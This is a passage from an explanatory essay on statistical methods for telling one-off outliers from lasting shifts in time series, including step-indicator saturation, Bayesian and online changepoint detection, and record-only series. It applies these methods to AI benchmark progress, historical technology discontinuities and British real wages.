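To identify a temporary surge, the search must date two steps. For a shift that began after observation 25 and ended at observation 35, split-half search with deletion dated each end correctly a little over half the time at 2 sigma and more than 90% of the time at 4 sigma. If the two errors are independent, it dates both ends of a 2-sigma surge correctly only about 30% of the time. Results were similar for two surges in one series, whether they went in the same direction or in opposite directions.

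False alarms become more common when the series contains real shifts. The gauge of the multi-path search rose to 3.8% with two equal surges of 2 sigma and was 1.8% with two of 4 sigma. Many of the extra false alarms are probably real steps with the wrong date, since a step one period off counts as false and the search misdates small shifts more often.

A one-off breakthrough is a single impulse in the growth series, so longer observation cannot strengthen its signal. Santos and Hendry put single outliers into series of 100 observations and searched with impulse indicators at 2.5% significance. They detected 41% of 2-sigma outliers, 77% of 3-sigma outliers and 96% of 4-sigma outliers. For a level shift over the last fifth of the sample, an impulse-only search at 1% significance had a 32% chance of detecting each affected observation at 2 sigma and an 84% chance at 4 sigma. It would therefore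 mark only six or seven of the 20 observations in a 2-sigma shift.

### Compared with a test for one break

Donald Andrews's test, published in 1993, tests for a single break at an unknown date in the central part of the sample, usually leaving out the first and last 15%. Nielsen and Qian compared it with the simple search that tests a whole block of steps at once. In series of 100 observations with a 2-sigma shift for the last tenth, the Andrews test detected the shift 89% of the time and the simple search 12%. With a 4-sigma shift for the last twentieth, the Andrews test detected it 52% of the time and the simple search 58%. When that late shift was raised to 8 sigma, the search almost always detected it, while the Andrews test fell to 40%. The search's advantage is even larger at the very end of the sample.

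The search in this comparison does not delete steps, so it understates what full SIS can do. Its 12% and 58% agree with the second row of the table above. Nielsen and Qian recommend the Andrews test, or Bai and Perron's extension of it to several breaks, when an analyst expects one or two well-separated breaks in the middle of the sample. They prefer SIS for late breaks and for pairs of breaks that nearly cancel out.

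Their example of such a pair is British output per hour worked, measured quarterly from 1980 to 2021. A model with constant growth up to 2019 passed the usual checks on its residuals, and the Andrews test gave only a marginal sign of a break, in 2004. The step search, run at 1% on the quarters from 2000 onwards, led to a model with average growth of 0.56% a quarter before 2000, 0.37% until 2008 and 0.04% until 2020. The last change is a fall in annual growth from about 1.5% to 0.2%, which is enormous for living standards but only about half a sigma.

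The evidence for the 2008 step is weaker than the story suggests. Its t-statistic was −2.7 in the search and about −2.2 after Nielsen and Qian refitted the model with the selected steps. Testing 87 candidate steps at the 1% level would produce about one false alarm by chance. The more thorough search in Doornik's software found two offsetting steps around 2008 with larger t-statistics, which strengthens the case. Still, even with 11 years of quarterly data before the pandemic, one of the most discussed economic slowdowns of the period remained close to the borderline.

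### The lasso and its relatives

Many analysts would try the lasso before a block search. Castle, Doornik and colleagues tested a closely related method, least angle regression, which also adds variables in stages. They chose the number of stages by cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and checks its predictions on the rest.

On clean series, this method had a gauge of only 1.7%. With one real shift of 5 or more observations, the gauge rose to between 5% and 6%. With two surges, it reached 16% to 17%, so the method kept about 16 false steps beside the four real ones. It also found more of the real steps than SIS did, and at 2 sigma it dated more than 80% of the real steps exactly.

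These results do not fit well with the paper's explanation that forward methods can fail to detect several shifts. In its simulations, least angle regression found the shifts but also kept too many irrelevant indicators. The comparison is also uneven, because any search keeps more real steps if it is allowed to keep more false ones, and SIS ran at a 1% level whenever there were shifts to find. The stronger argument for SIS is that an analyst can set its gauge beforehand, whereas the gauge of least angle regression depends on how many shifts the series contains, which the analyst does not know.

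### A Bayesian version

*Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2026) keeps the saturated set of steps but replaces the significance tests with Bayesian inference. The analyst first chooses a prior, which describes how probable different values of a coefficient are, and then updates it with the data. The prior for each step has two parts, a "spike" exactly at zero, meaning no break, and a "slab" that covers the possible sizes of a real break.

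The main innovation is the shape of the slab. An ordinary slab gives plenty of probability to breaks very close to zero, which the data can hardly distinguish from no break, so evidence against a spurious break grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of observations. Konrad and colleagues use a slab with long tails and a density that falls to zero at zero. This makes the evidence grow almost exponentially, while estimates of large breaks hardly shrink. They prove that a slab of this kind is necessary to control false discoveries when the number of candidate steps grows with the length of the series.

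The method gives the probability of a break at each date and, by default, reports a break when that probability exceeds 50%. This is easier to interpret than a t-statistic selected by a search. When the date is uncertain, the analyst can calculate the probability of a break somewhere in a window of two or three periods. The default thresholds rise to about 67% for two periods and 83% for three, since a wider window is more likely to include a break by chance. Konrad and colleagues also prove that a break of fixed size cannot be dated exactly, however long the series, which is consistent with the near misses in the 2015 simulations.

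The analyst still has to choose the scale of the slab and the prior probability of a break at each date. In their simulations, Konrad and colleagues set the scale so that a real break has only a 1% prior probability of being smaller than 1 sigma. The prior probability of a break is 50% by default, which implies breaks at half of all dates on average, and the method relies on the slab to reject nearly all of them.

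Their simulations used panels of ten series with 30 observations each, and 100 panels for every setting. In the sparse setting, four series had one break each. In the dense setting, eight series had breaks, and four of those had two. They compared the Bayesian method with a step search at the 1% level and an adaptive version of the lasso. In the sparse setting, the Bayesian method and the step search performed about equally, though the Bayesian method found slightly fewer real breaks and made fewer false claims. The lasso did much worse. In the dense setting, the step search became less accurate, even for breaks larger than 3 sigma, while the Bayesian method kept its accuracy.

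A researcher with one short series and one suspicious jump is roughly in the sparse setting, where the Bayesian method gives a direct probability but no clear gain in accuracy. The method should help more with a panel of many benchmarks or countries that each have several breaks.

Konrad and colleagues also reanalysed carbon dioxide emissions from transport in 15 European countries between 1995 and 2018. Their method found most of the large reductions that an earlier step search had found and several more, for example in France, Italy and Denmark. They matched the new breaks to climate policies. Unlike in a simulation, the true break dates are unknown, so the extra breaks may be real reductions or false alarms. A matching policy is only weak evidence that a break is real, because European governments introduced transport policies so often in this period.

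### Fat tails

These false-alarm rates all depend on the shape of the noise distribution. If it has fat tails, with extreme values more common than in a normal distribution, the search treats some ordinary draws as outliers. Castle, Doornik and colleagues acknowledge this for impulses and expect the same for steps.

Santos and colleagues simulated series of 300 observations from a fat-tailed distribution, Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom. The search kept 15.6 impulses on average with a cut-off of 2, and 8.1 with a cut-off of 2.5. They saw little evidence of excess retention, because fat tails also inflate the estimated sigma and so raise the threshold for every observation. That is fair at a cut-off of 2, where normal noise would give about 13.7 impulses, but at 2.5 normal noise would give only 3.7, less than half of what they found.

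The gap widens at stricter significance levels. By a rough calculation, a level that should produce one false alarm in 2,000 tests produces about one in 125 with this fat-tailed noise. Analysts can check the residuals for normality after the search, as Nielsen and Qian recommend, though this check has little power in a short series. The Andrews test does not require a known noise distribution.

### Curves that look like shifts

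A smooth curve and a sudden shift can produce similar data, so a search that includes only one of them will tend to find it. Castle, Doornik and colleagues simulated a series whose mean shifted once, after observation 35, and paired it with an irrelevant explanatory variable that fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The candidates included this variable, its square and its cube. When the shift was 4 sigma, a search without step indicators kept these irrelevant terms between 83% and 96% of the time, because the curve resembled the shift. A search that included step indicators kept the irrelevant terms 1% or 2% of the time and found the correct step in 94% of cases.

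They also tested the reverse case, in which the curve was real and there was no shift. Adding the steps lowered the chance of keeping each genuine term from about 68% to between 56% and 63%. They describe SIS as insurance, and on these figures the drop is modest.

In both experiments, however, the candidates included the right explanation. If the true path is a smooth curve but the candidates are all steps, the search has to approximate the curve with a series of steps, each of which looks like a lasting shift. This could happen with a benchmark whose maximum score is 100%. Gains shrink as models approach the maximum, so a step search on the growth series could report a lasting slowdown when models simply have few questions left to improve on. Adding a curve that levels off at 100% to the candidates would let the analyst compare the two explanations.

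## Series that trend and series that keep only records

Most of the theory and simulations so far concern series that vary around a constant mean. Progress series rise over time, and a step search whose baseline model has only a constant will detect shifts in them even when none occurred.

Suppose a group's scores rise by 2 points a quarter for 20 quarters, from 2 to 40, with a sigma of 1. A single step at the midpoint, from an average of 11 to an average of 31, has a t-statistic of about 7. Scores still rise within each half, so the search keeps adding steps. Three steps that divide the series into five-quarter stretches have t-statistics of nearly 5 each, and the fitted line looks like three breakthroughs with stagnation in between.

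The staircase also makes the forecast worse. It predicts 36 for the next quarter, the average of the last five, but the ordinary pace leads to 42, so a normal score would be 6 points above the forecast. Because the model treats the climb within each stretch as noise, it estimates sigma at about 3.3 instead of 1 and would miss a real jump of 3 points.

### The Autobox dispute

The developers of Autobox, a forecasting program, ran into this problem when they compared their product with the R package gets. They used a series of 36 observations with an upward trend and a change, mainly in its seasonal pattern, around observation 18. The search in gets returned several steps, only one of which coincided with the real change, and this made indicator saturation look unreliable.

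Felix Pretis, who helped write the gets package, replied to the blog in Climate Econometrics' *Indicator Saturation to Detect Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2017). The blog had mostly used the default settings, which fit a constant and search for steps. According to Pretis, the extra steps approximated the trend that the model lacked.

He then repeated the search with better models. In one, he included a linear trend that the search could not delete and looked for impulses at a significance level of 1/36. This search found outliers from observation 19 onwards, and adding steps to the candidates did not change the result. In another, he modelled growth using the previous quarter's growth as an explanatory variable, and the impulse search again identified the problematic period. Finally, he multiplied each step by a dummy for each of the four seasons and found a change in the fourth season's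 pattern from observation 17.

Pretis was right about the model, and the arithmetic of the staircase supports him, but he chose his models knowing where the change was. The run of outliers from observation 19 also shows only that something happened. The seasonal steps describe what happened, but an analyst has to think of including them. Climate Econometrics makes the similar point that a statistician using an automated search must still specify a sensible regression.

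### Searching for bends

The search can let the trend change slope instead of forcing a single trend on the whole series. Trend-indicator saturation (TIS) does this with a trend indicator for every date. *Indicator Saturation*, a help page for the commercial statistics program EViews, lists TIS alongside the impulse and step searches.

The difference between two neighbouring trend indicators is a step, so it takes two of them, with opposite signs, to represent a lasting jump in level, and three to represent an isolated fluke. Counting every retained trend indicator as a change of pace therefore overstates the number of changes.

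In *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) applied trend indicator saturation (TIS) to the logarithm of monthly British consumer prices from January 2010 to March 2021. They kept an overall trend in the model and set the significance level at 0.01%, at which a series of this length without breaks should almost never produce a false alarm. The search still retained ten trend indicators. Two of them, ending in December 2018 and January 2019, have coefficients of 1.04 and −1.3 and together amount mostly to a drop in prices within one month.

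Ten bends in eleven years is a lot, even after allowing for such pairs. British prices may have changed pace that often, or the search may have fitted lines to a price level that wanders rather than following any line, bent or straight. A test did find that Castle and colleagues' residuals depended on their own past values.

### Fixed and drifting trends

There are two simple ways to write down a series that climbs by b each period:

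fixed trend: score = a + b·t + noise

drifting trend: score = previous score + b + noise

Noise in one quarter has no effect on the next if the trend is fixed, but it stays in the level permanently if the trend drifts, so the series has no line to return to. Econometricians call the first kind of series trend-stationary and the second difference-stationary, because taking differences (which gives the growth series) makes the second kind stable.

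Perron disagreed with Kejriwal and Lopez on this question for national output. Abdikhadir (2025), in *Modelling Nonstationary Time Series using Trend-Stationary Hypothesis*, traces the popularity of drifting trends to a 1982 study by Nelson and Plosser and tries to revive fixed trends. His model, a trend with bends plus seasonality and short-lived noise, forecast better than the standard drifting models on 72 series from a forecasting competition. The trend can bend but not jump, so the model could represent a one-off breakthrough only as a short steep stretch between two bends.

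The choice between a fixed and a drifting trend changes how an analyst interprets a surprise. After the earlier scores of 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 and 58, an analyst who assumes a fixed trend and treats the 58 as noise expects 52 next, while one who assumes a drifting trend expects 60. If 60 arrives, the first analyst has been surprised twice and needs to add a step to the model. The second has seen an ordinary quarter, because a drifting trend predicts a higher level after any good quarter, and has learned nothing about whether the pace has changed.

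The difference is larger still for a change of pace. Suppose the pace rises by d per quarter and the analyst knows the old line exactly. After n quarters at the new pace, the t-statistics are roughly

fixed trend: (d/sigma) · √(n(n+1)(2n+1)/6)

drifting trend: (d/sigma) · √n

Sigma is the scatter around the line for a fixed trend and the scatter of the quarterly gains for a drifting trend. If d is half a sigma, the t-statistic reaches 2.7 after four quarters with a fixed trend. With a drifting trend, it takes 27 quarters, nearly seven years, to reach 2.6, because a run of good luck produces the same gap as a faster pace and only many more gains can separate the two.

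An analyst who wrongly assumes a fixed trend will therefore mistake accumulated luck for changes of pace. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995), in *Spurious Break*, proved that the usual estimate of a break date can fall near the middle of a drifting series that has no break. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, showed that a standard criterion for choosing the number of breaks selects far too many in such a series. They suggest that this criterion is a fair proxy for what people conclude by looking at the chart, so a bend spotted by eye in a drifting series deserves the same suspicion. An analyst who makes the opposite mistake, assuming drift when the trend is fixed, will recognise a real change years late.

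Some models allow for both gradual drift and sudden changes. In *Outlier Detection in Structural Time Series Models*, Marczak and Proietti (2014) let the level and slope drift and also searched for impulses or steps. They applied this method to monthly industrial production in five European countries up to January 2014 to see how it would classify the 2008–09 slump. In France, the impulse search marked the nine months from November 2008 to July 2009 as low outliers, which treats the slump as temporary. The step search found one permanent drop in November 2008. The other countries showed broadly the same contrast.

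The slump can be modelled as either lasting or temporary, because a trend that is free to drift can make up the difference afterwards. Marczak and Proietti included only one kind of indicator in each search, so their choice of indicator determined which result they got.

### Outliers in the price of carbon

Companies in the European Union's emissions trading system need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they trade these permits. Friedrich, Fries and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices*, studied the weekly permit price from January 2008 to October 2018. They ran four tests for drift. Three of them, including one that allowed a smooth shift in the trend, did not reject drift, and the fourth rejected a fixed trend. The researchers therefore worked with returns, the weekly changes in the log price, which are a growth series.

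Friedrich and colleagues' regression was not designed for sudden jumps, so they ran IIS on the returns at the 0.5% level. It found ten outliers, while chance would produce two or three among 538 clean observations. Coal, gas and oil prices, together with temperature, accounted for three of the ten. Friedrich and colleagues deleted the other seven and repeated the analysis, and their conclusions did not change.

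An outlying return is a lasting jump in the price. If a €10 permit loses 30% in one week, a normal return the next week leaves it near €7. A single mispriced week would have produced two outliers in a row, and none of the ten outliers fell in consecutive weeks. In a progress series, such outliers would be one-off breakthroughs or setbacks.

Deleting those weeks was reasonable for a study of how permit prices respond to fuel prices week by week, but they would be among the most informative in the sample for someone asking how far the price had moved and why.

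The impulse search also missed the biggest event of the decade, the price's climb from about €10 in March 2018 to €25 by the end of the year. The last outlier it found was in December 2016. The rise consisted of many fairly good weeks, none of them extreme, which is a shift in the mean of the growth series and calls for a step indicator. A separate test for explosive growth did detect the rise and dated its start to March 2018, the month the EU adopted a reform to cut the supply of permits.

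### When only the best result counts

Many progress series keep only the best result so far. This is natural for a leaderboard, but it removes the evidence an analyst needs to recognise a fluke. The table gives two invented histories, each with a surprise in the fifth quarter.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores if the 58 was a fluke | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 58 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 62 |
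| Scores if the gain was real and a pause followed | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 58 | 57 | 58 | 56 | 58 | 57 | 60 | 62 |
| Record series in both cases | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 60 | 62 |

In the first history, the score drops by 8 in the sixth quarter, which shows that the earlier jump was a fluke. The record cannot fall, so its gains are 2, 2, 2, 12, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2. An analyst who sees only the bottom row will find a lasting jump in level, and no choice of significance level will help.

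The fluke also distorts the later quarters. Five quarters without a gain look like a slowdown, and the return to gains of 2 looks like a recovery, although the underlying scores kept the same pace throughout. A fluke holds the record until ordinary progress catches up, which takes about the fluke's size divided by the pace, here 10 / 2 = 5 quarters.

Flat stretches cause trouble even when every score is accurate. Suppose models improve by 1 point a month and a new one comes out every six months. A monthly record series is then 40 for six months, 46 for the next six, then 52, then 58. Three steps fit it perfectly, and a forced trend does not remove them because the record really does rise in steps. In the growth series, most values are exactly zero. If one half of a split-half search contains only zeros, its standard deviation is zero and every gain in the other half is infinitely significant,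 a case that the proofs about false alarms do not cover.

Records also depend on how many attempts people make. If ten models of equal true quality take a noisy test one after another, the record will rise about twice after the first score. If the number of models tested each quarter goes from two to ten, the best score of the quarter rises by about 1 sigma on average, even if the models don't improve. When releases are becoming more frequent, part of any speed-up in the records may come from the extra attempts.

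The obvious remedy is to use every result instead of only the records. The median score of each quarter's releases, or the score at some fixed rank, can fall as well as rise, and it depends much less on the number of attempts than a record does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, has to decide which models to count when it prepares its data. When a single record looks suspicious, testing that model again on fresh questions is better than any regression.

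Some series keep only records, such as lists of the fastest known algorithms. In these, the wait for the next record can help show whether a jump was real. If it was and progress continues at the old pace, the next record should come after about the usual interval, whereas after a fluke it should come only when ordinary progress has caught up. A prompt new record is therefore decent evidence that the jump was real, but a long wait is ambiguous, since it could also mean that a real gain was followed by a pause.

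Modelling gains instead of levels deals with the trend, provided the analyst computes the gains from all the results rather than from the series of records. The gains should also be measured per unit of time. Suppose three successive models gain 2, 2 and 6 points, and the first two each came out one quarter after their predecessors but the third came out three quarters after its own. The pace was 2 points a quarter throughout, though the last gain looks like a breakthrough if the release dates are ignored. For the same reason, a trend indicator should rise with elapsed months, not with the number of releases.

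The noise needs a similar adjustment if the trend drifts, because noise then accumulates over the gap. A gain over three quarters has √3 times the standard deviation of a gain over one, and an analyst who ignores this will keep finding false breakthroughs after long gaps. If the trend is fixed, the length of the gap doesn't affect the noise.

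## What the newest observation can and cannot show

The earlier scores establish the old path and the noise around it, so a regression can show that the latest score is 8 sigma above expectation. It cannot show whether the next one will be too. Take a series of T observations that ends with the surprise:

impulse indicator for date T: 0, 0, …, 0, 1

step indicator that switches on at date T: 0, 0, …, 0, 1

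An impulse indicator for the last date, T, and a step indicator that starts at T are the same variable. They get the same coefficient and t-statistic and leave the same residuals, so no test on the series can separate them, however large the jump is or however long the earlier series is. A trend indicator that starts to rise at T is also identical. If a search program includes all three, which one it reports for the last date depends on how its programmers arranged the search.

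The readings differ only in their forecasts. After the jump to 58, an impulse in the growth series gives a forecast of 60 for the next quarter, and a step gives 68.

Econometricians knew of this limit before indicator saturation existed. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, sort surprises into four types: an error at one date, a permanent shift in level, a temporary change that fades, and a shock that spreads through the series' own dynamics. They conclude that nobody can tell these types apart empirically at the last observation, where the estimated effect is the same for all four.

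Knowledge from outside the series can still favour one reading. If marking errors on some test often add 20 points and no new method has ever added more than 10, a 20-point jump is probably an error. But that judgement relies on the history of marking errors, and the regression provides only the size of the jump.

### Odds after a second observation

With one more measurement, the data no longer support an outlier and a lasting shift equally. Let x1 and x2 be the amounts, in sigmas, by which the first and second surprising observations exceed the old mean. Suppose for now that the analyst knows that mean and sigma exactly. Before seeing the data, the analyst considers every size of jump equally plausible, whether the jump is an outlier or a lasting shift.

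If the first observation was an outlier, the second is ordinary noise, and its probability density is proportional to exp(−x2²/2). If the shift is lasting, both observations contain the same jump, which cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The difference x2 − x1 is then pure noise with a variance of 2, and its density, on the same scale, is (1/√2) · exp(−(x2 − x1)²/4). Dividing the second density by the first gives the odds for a lasting shift:

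odds = (1/√2) · exp(x2²/2 − (x2 − x1)²/4)

The third column of the table applies this formula. The fourth compares the lasting shift with Chen and Liu's temporary change, using their recommended setting, in which 70% of the effect carries over from each period to the next.

| First excess | Second excess | Lasting shift or single outlier? | Lasting shift or fading change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 300 to 1 for the shift | about even |
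| 4 | 2 | 2 to 1 for the shift | 2.5 to 1 for the fading change |
| 4 | 0.5 | 27 to 1 for the outlier | 4 to 1 for the fading change |
| 2 | 2 | 5 to 1 for the shift | about even |

The second observation provides most of the evidence, because support for a lasting shift requires a second value that is far from the old mean and close to the first. If the first observation is 4 sigma above the old mean, the odds between a one-off and a lasting shift are even when the second is about 1.8 sigma above it. Two observations of 2 sigma give odds of only 5 to 1 for a lasting shift, even though they are equal, because noise alone reaches 2 sigma fairly often.

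Odds of 300 to 1 against a single outlier are not evidence against an effect that fades by 30% a period. A temporary surge is even harder to distinguish from a regime change, because the odds between the two stay at exactly 1 to 1 until the surge ends.

In a level series with a fixed trend, the odds compare an anomaly with a lasting gain, while in a growth series they compare a one-off breakthrough with a regime change. The weakness of the growth version is that it assumes the new pace equals the first jump. Suppose the score after 58 is 62, as at the start of the mixed case, where a one-off gain and a modest change of pace arrive together. With a sigma of 1, the excesses are 8 and 2, and the formula gives odds of about 1,500 to 1 in favor of a one-off breakthrough, even though the pace has doubled from 2 to 4. An analyst can avoid this by setting the first jump aside and judging only the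 gains after it. Two gains of 4 in a row then have a t-statistic of 2.8, and three have 3.5.

Treating the old mean and sigma as known also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the analyst estimates the mean from twelve earlier observations, the 300 to 1 for excesses of 4 and 3.5 drops to about 200 to 1. Estimating sigma from them too lowers it to roughly 50 to 1, because the true noise may be larger than the estimate. The potency figures for step searches came from longer series and mostly from shifts that lasted at least five observations, so they can't be relied on for a shift that is two observations old.

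During this waiting period, Castle and colleagues add an impulse indicator for each large forecast error as it arrives and use it to correct the forecast. They then test whether an outlier, a location shift or a broken trend can replace the impulses. They applied this procedure to British inflation, which rose from mid-2021 to over 9% in 2022 while the Bank of England made large forecast errors. Successive errors that have the same sign and keep growing suggest a change of slope. In the invented scores, a regime change leaves the level 8, 16 and then 24 points above the old line, while a one-off breakthrough leaves it 8 points above each time. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, found in simulations that detecting a change of slope and forecasting from it is feasible after two or three periods.

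### Where the prior comes from

The formula measures only the evidence in the two observations. To get the final odds, the analyst multiplies the result by the prior odds, which are the ratio of lasting shifts to outliers among surprises of this kind. If outliers are 50 times as common as lasting shifts, odds of 300 to 1 become 6 to 1, and the 5 to 1 from two observations of 2 sigma becomes 10 to 1 against a lasting shift. With only one observation, the evidence is exactly neutral, so the final odds equal the prior odds.

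AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) is a starting point for estimating how often technological progress jumps abruptly. The research group looked for past jumps in other fields to learn whether AI progress might jump too. It collected about ninety suggestions, many of them from the public, and found usable data for 38 trends, from the size of ships to the temperature at which materials superconduct.

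The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous pace. If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". They called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from the earlier trend.

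Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps. In a reply to *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate attempt to estimate a base rate, a member of the project agreed that the investigation gives no evidence about how common jumps are overall.

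The yardstick also makes the figures hard to apply to AI scores. The invented jump from 48 to 58 is five quarters of progress in one, so it came one year early and would not count. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped set off the current wave of AI, did not count either. It was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

The investigation is more useful for estimating how often a new pace follows a real jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. She therefore thinks a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, though she calls this a quick observation and says the team did not measure it carefully.

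Of the 20 trends that had a jump, 14, or about 70%, had one that came with a change of pace. But an analyst facing a single jump needs to know what share of jumps begin a new pace. AI Impacts counted 88 jumps, so at least 14 of the 88, or 16%, did. The true share could be much higher.

Part of the association also comes from the method. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the project generally recognised a faster trend only at the third point, after two jumps in a row. Until then, it compared each new point with the old pace. The record temperature for superconductors went from rising by 0.41 kelvin a year to rising by 5.7, so one year at the new pace equals about 14 years at the old one. A change of pace that large would count as a jump of more than ten years even without a sudden leap in progress.

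The individual histories include examples of all four readings of a surprise. Superconductors had a regime change. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s and about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, was closer to a one-off, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The Pyramid of Djoser began a surge in which Egyptian builders went from 62.5 metres to 146.5 in about a century, after which nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858 and then failed, so messages went by ship again until 1866. That month was an anomaly in the series of message speeds, even though the cable did carry messages.

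If the analyst already believes a jump is real, rough prior odds of 1 to 5 for a new pace seem defensible, given the 16%. Gains of 4 and then 3.5 sigma above the old mean, with their likelihood ratio of 50 to 1, raise those odds to 10 to 1. Two gains of 2 sigma raise them to about even.

### Deciding in advance how much evidence a shift needs

An analyst who calculates the odds only after seeing an exciting score will be tempted to adjust the prior. Methods for monitoring data as they arrive avoid this by requiring the analyst to choose the settings beforehand.

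Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, divide a series into segments, each with its own mean. Each observation adds a loss that depends on its distance from its segment's mean, each new segment adds a fixed penalty, and the program finds the division with the lowest total. With the usual squared-error loss, a sufficiently extreme observation always gets its own segment. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that the same happens with any loss that grows without limit, so they use one that stops growing beyond a certain distance from the mean.

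Suppose the old mean gain is well established at 2 with a sigma of 1, and an analyst caps the loss at 9 (an error of 3 sigma) and sets the penalty for opening a new segment at 18. When a gain of 10 arrives, keeping it in the old segment adds a loss of 9, which is less than the penalty, so the program treats it as an outlier. After a second gain of 10, the combined loss equals the penalty. After a third, the combined loss is 27 and the program reports a shift. Under squared error, the first gain would have added a loss of 64, and the program would have reported a shift at once.

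In general, every segment must contain more observations than the penalty divided by the cap. The analyst commits to this rule, which matters most in short series. In their simulations on series of 150 or more observations, Fearnhead and Rigaill set the penalty at roughly 2·ln(n) for n observations, in units of sigma squared. For 20 observations that is only about 6, less than the cap of 9, so one extreme score at the end would again count as a shift.

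They tested the method on readings from a probe in a borehole. The readings change abruptly where the rock changes, but the probe also sometimes malfunctions and returns clusters of very low values, which most earlier analyses had removed by hand. With the capped loss, the method found all the obvious changes and did not flag the clusters, because bad readings usually vary more among themselves than readings from a new layer of rock. The term (x2 − x1)² in the odds formula also measures how closely readings agree. Their settings imply a minimum of 18 observations per segment, and the method took 21 to 27 observations to detect each change except the last, which took 40. It tends to treat a real shift shorter than the minimum as a run of outliers. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) uses the same capped loss in another detector for streaming data.

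Bayesian online detection tracks the probability of each possible number of observations since the last change. When a new value arrives, it compares how well the current regime and a fresh one predict that value. A fresh regime has a very broad prior, so it nearly always predicts an outlier better, and the standard version reports a change after almost every outlier. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, change the updating rule so that an observation's influence first grows with its distance from the prediction and then shrinks. For linear regression models, they prove that with suitable settings a single outlier, however extreme, can never make a change more likely than no change. Assuming fat-tailed noise would barely help, because it makes an outlier more probable under both the old regime and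 the new one.

On the borehole data, more than 90% of the changes the standard method reported were false when the analyst used the most probable run length at each date. Using the most probable division of the whole series instead lowered this to just over 40%. The robust version reported no outliers as changes. On nitrogen oxide levels at 29 London measuring stations, it found one change, at the introduction of the congestion charge in February 2003. Nobody knows the true changes in such data, so these error rates depend on the researchers' judgement of which changes are real. The analyst also sets a prior rate of change, which was one per hundred observations in one of the researchers' examples. A base rate like AI Impacts' would be used to set this prior.

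Neither method can make a large jump conclusive on its first day. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, derive how long any detector must wait when a small share of the observations can take any value. Larger jumps shorten the wait only up to a point, because a fluke can be as large as a real shift. Beyond that point, the wait depends on how many flukes in a row are plausible. If one result in twenty is spurious, two in a row happen by chance once in 400 pairs and three in a row once in 8,000 triples. For 20 earlier observations and a 5% risk of a false alarm, their formula gives a wait of about two observations, ignoring constants that the theory does not specify. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which would not hold if leaked test questions inflated both the first and second scores.

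### Before the next data point

A research group can find out whether a score was an anomaly without waiting a quarter. It can train the model again from a different random start and score it on new questions. If the published score was the best of several attempts, the group can estimate the gain from the repeat runs alone.

Measuring the same system on other tests is often easier. The odds formula also applies to two tests, with x1 and x2 as the excesses on each. If a real improvement would raise both by about the same number of sigmas, excesses of 4 on the first and 3.5 on the second give odds of 300 to 1 against an error confined to the first. An excess of only 0.5 on the second is harder to interpret, because the first score may be wrong or the improvement may be real but limited to one kind of problem.

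The group cannot learn anything about the pace by running more tests today, because each series still ends at the surprise. Measuring more often does not help if the trend drifts. Monthly gains are a third as large as quarterly ones and have 1/√3 as much noise, but there are three times as many of them, so the t-statistic for a change of pace after a year is the same.

Researchers can use ablation to test the pace without waiting for later observations. They remove a system's components one at a time to find which of them produces the gain, then push that component further and see whether another gain follows. Something similar happened with superconductors. The first material of a new family, in 1986, worked at only about 30 kelvin, close to the existing record. Researchers then tried related compounds, and within a year one worked above 90 kelvin.

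## British real wages after 1945

British real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) began to grow faster around the end of the Second World War, and the faster growth lasted for more than sixty years. An economist in 1960 could not have known it would last that long. Castle and Hendry ran SIS on annual real wage growth since 1860, at the 0.5% significance level, and found an upward shift in 1945, from an average of 0.7% a year to 1.8%.

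Because growth compounds, real wages would have risen about threefold over the whole period at 0.7% a year, and about sixteenfold at 1.8%. They actually rose about sevenfold. Castle and Hendry put the rise at over twelvefold in *Real wage productivity nexus*, a column for general readers, but 85 years at 0.7% followed by 66 years at 1.8% would produce only about a sixfold rise.

### The wage data

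Castle and Hendry (2008), in *The Long-Run Determinants of UK Wages, 1860–2004*, assembled the annual series from official statistics and historians' reconstructions. They used two measures of pay, hourly wage rates and average weekly earnings, which also depend on hours worked. They divided both by the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces. The table gives the average real growth of each in percent a year, with the standard deviation in brackets.

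| Period | Hourly wage rates | Weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 to 1913 | 0.9 (2.0) | 0.9 (1.5) |
| 1914 to 1945 | 0.6 (5.0) | 1.1 (3.8) |
| All years before 1945 | 0.7 (3.5) | 1.0 (2.6) |
| After 1945 | 1.8 (1.8) | 1.9 (2.0) |

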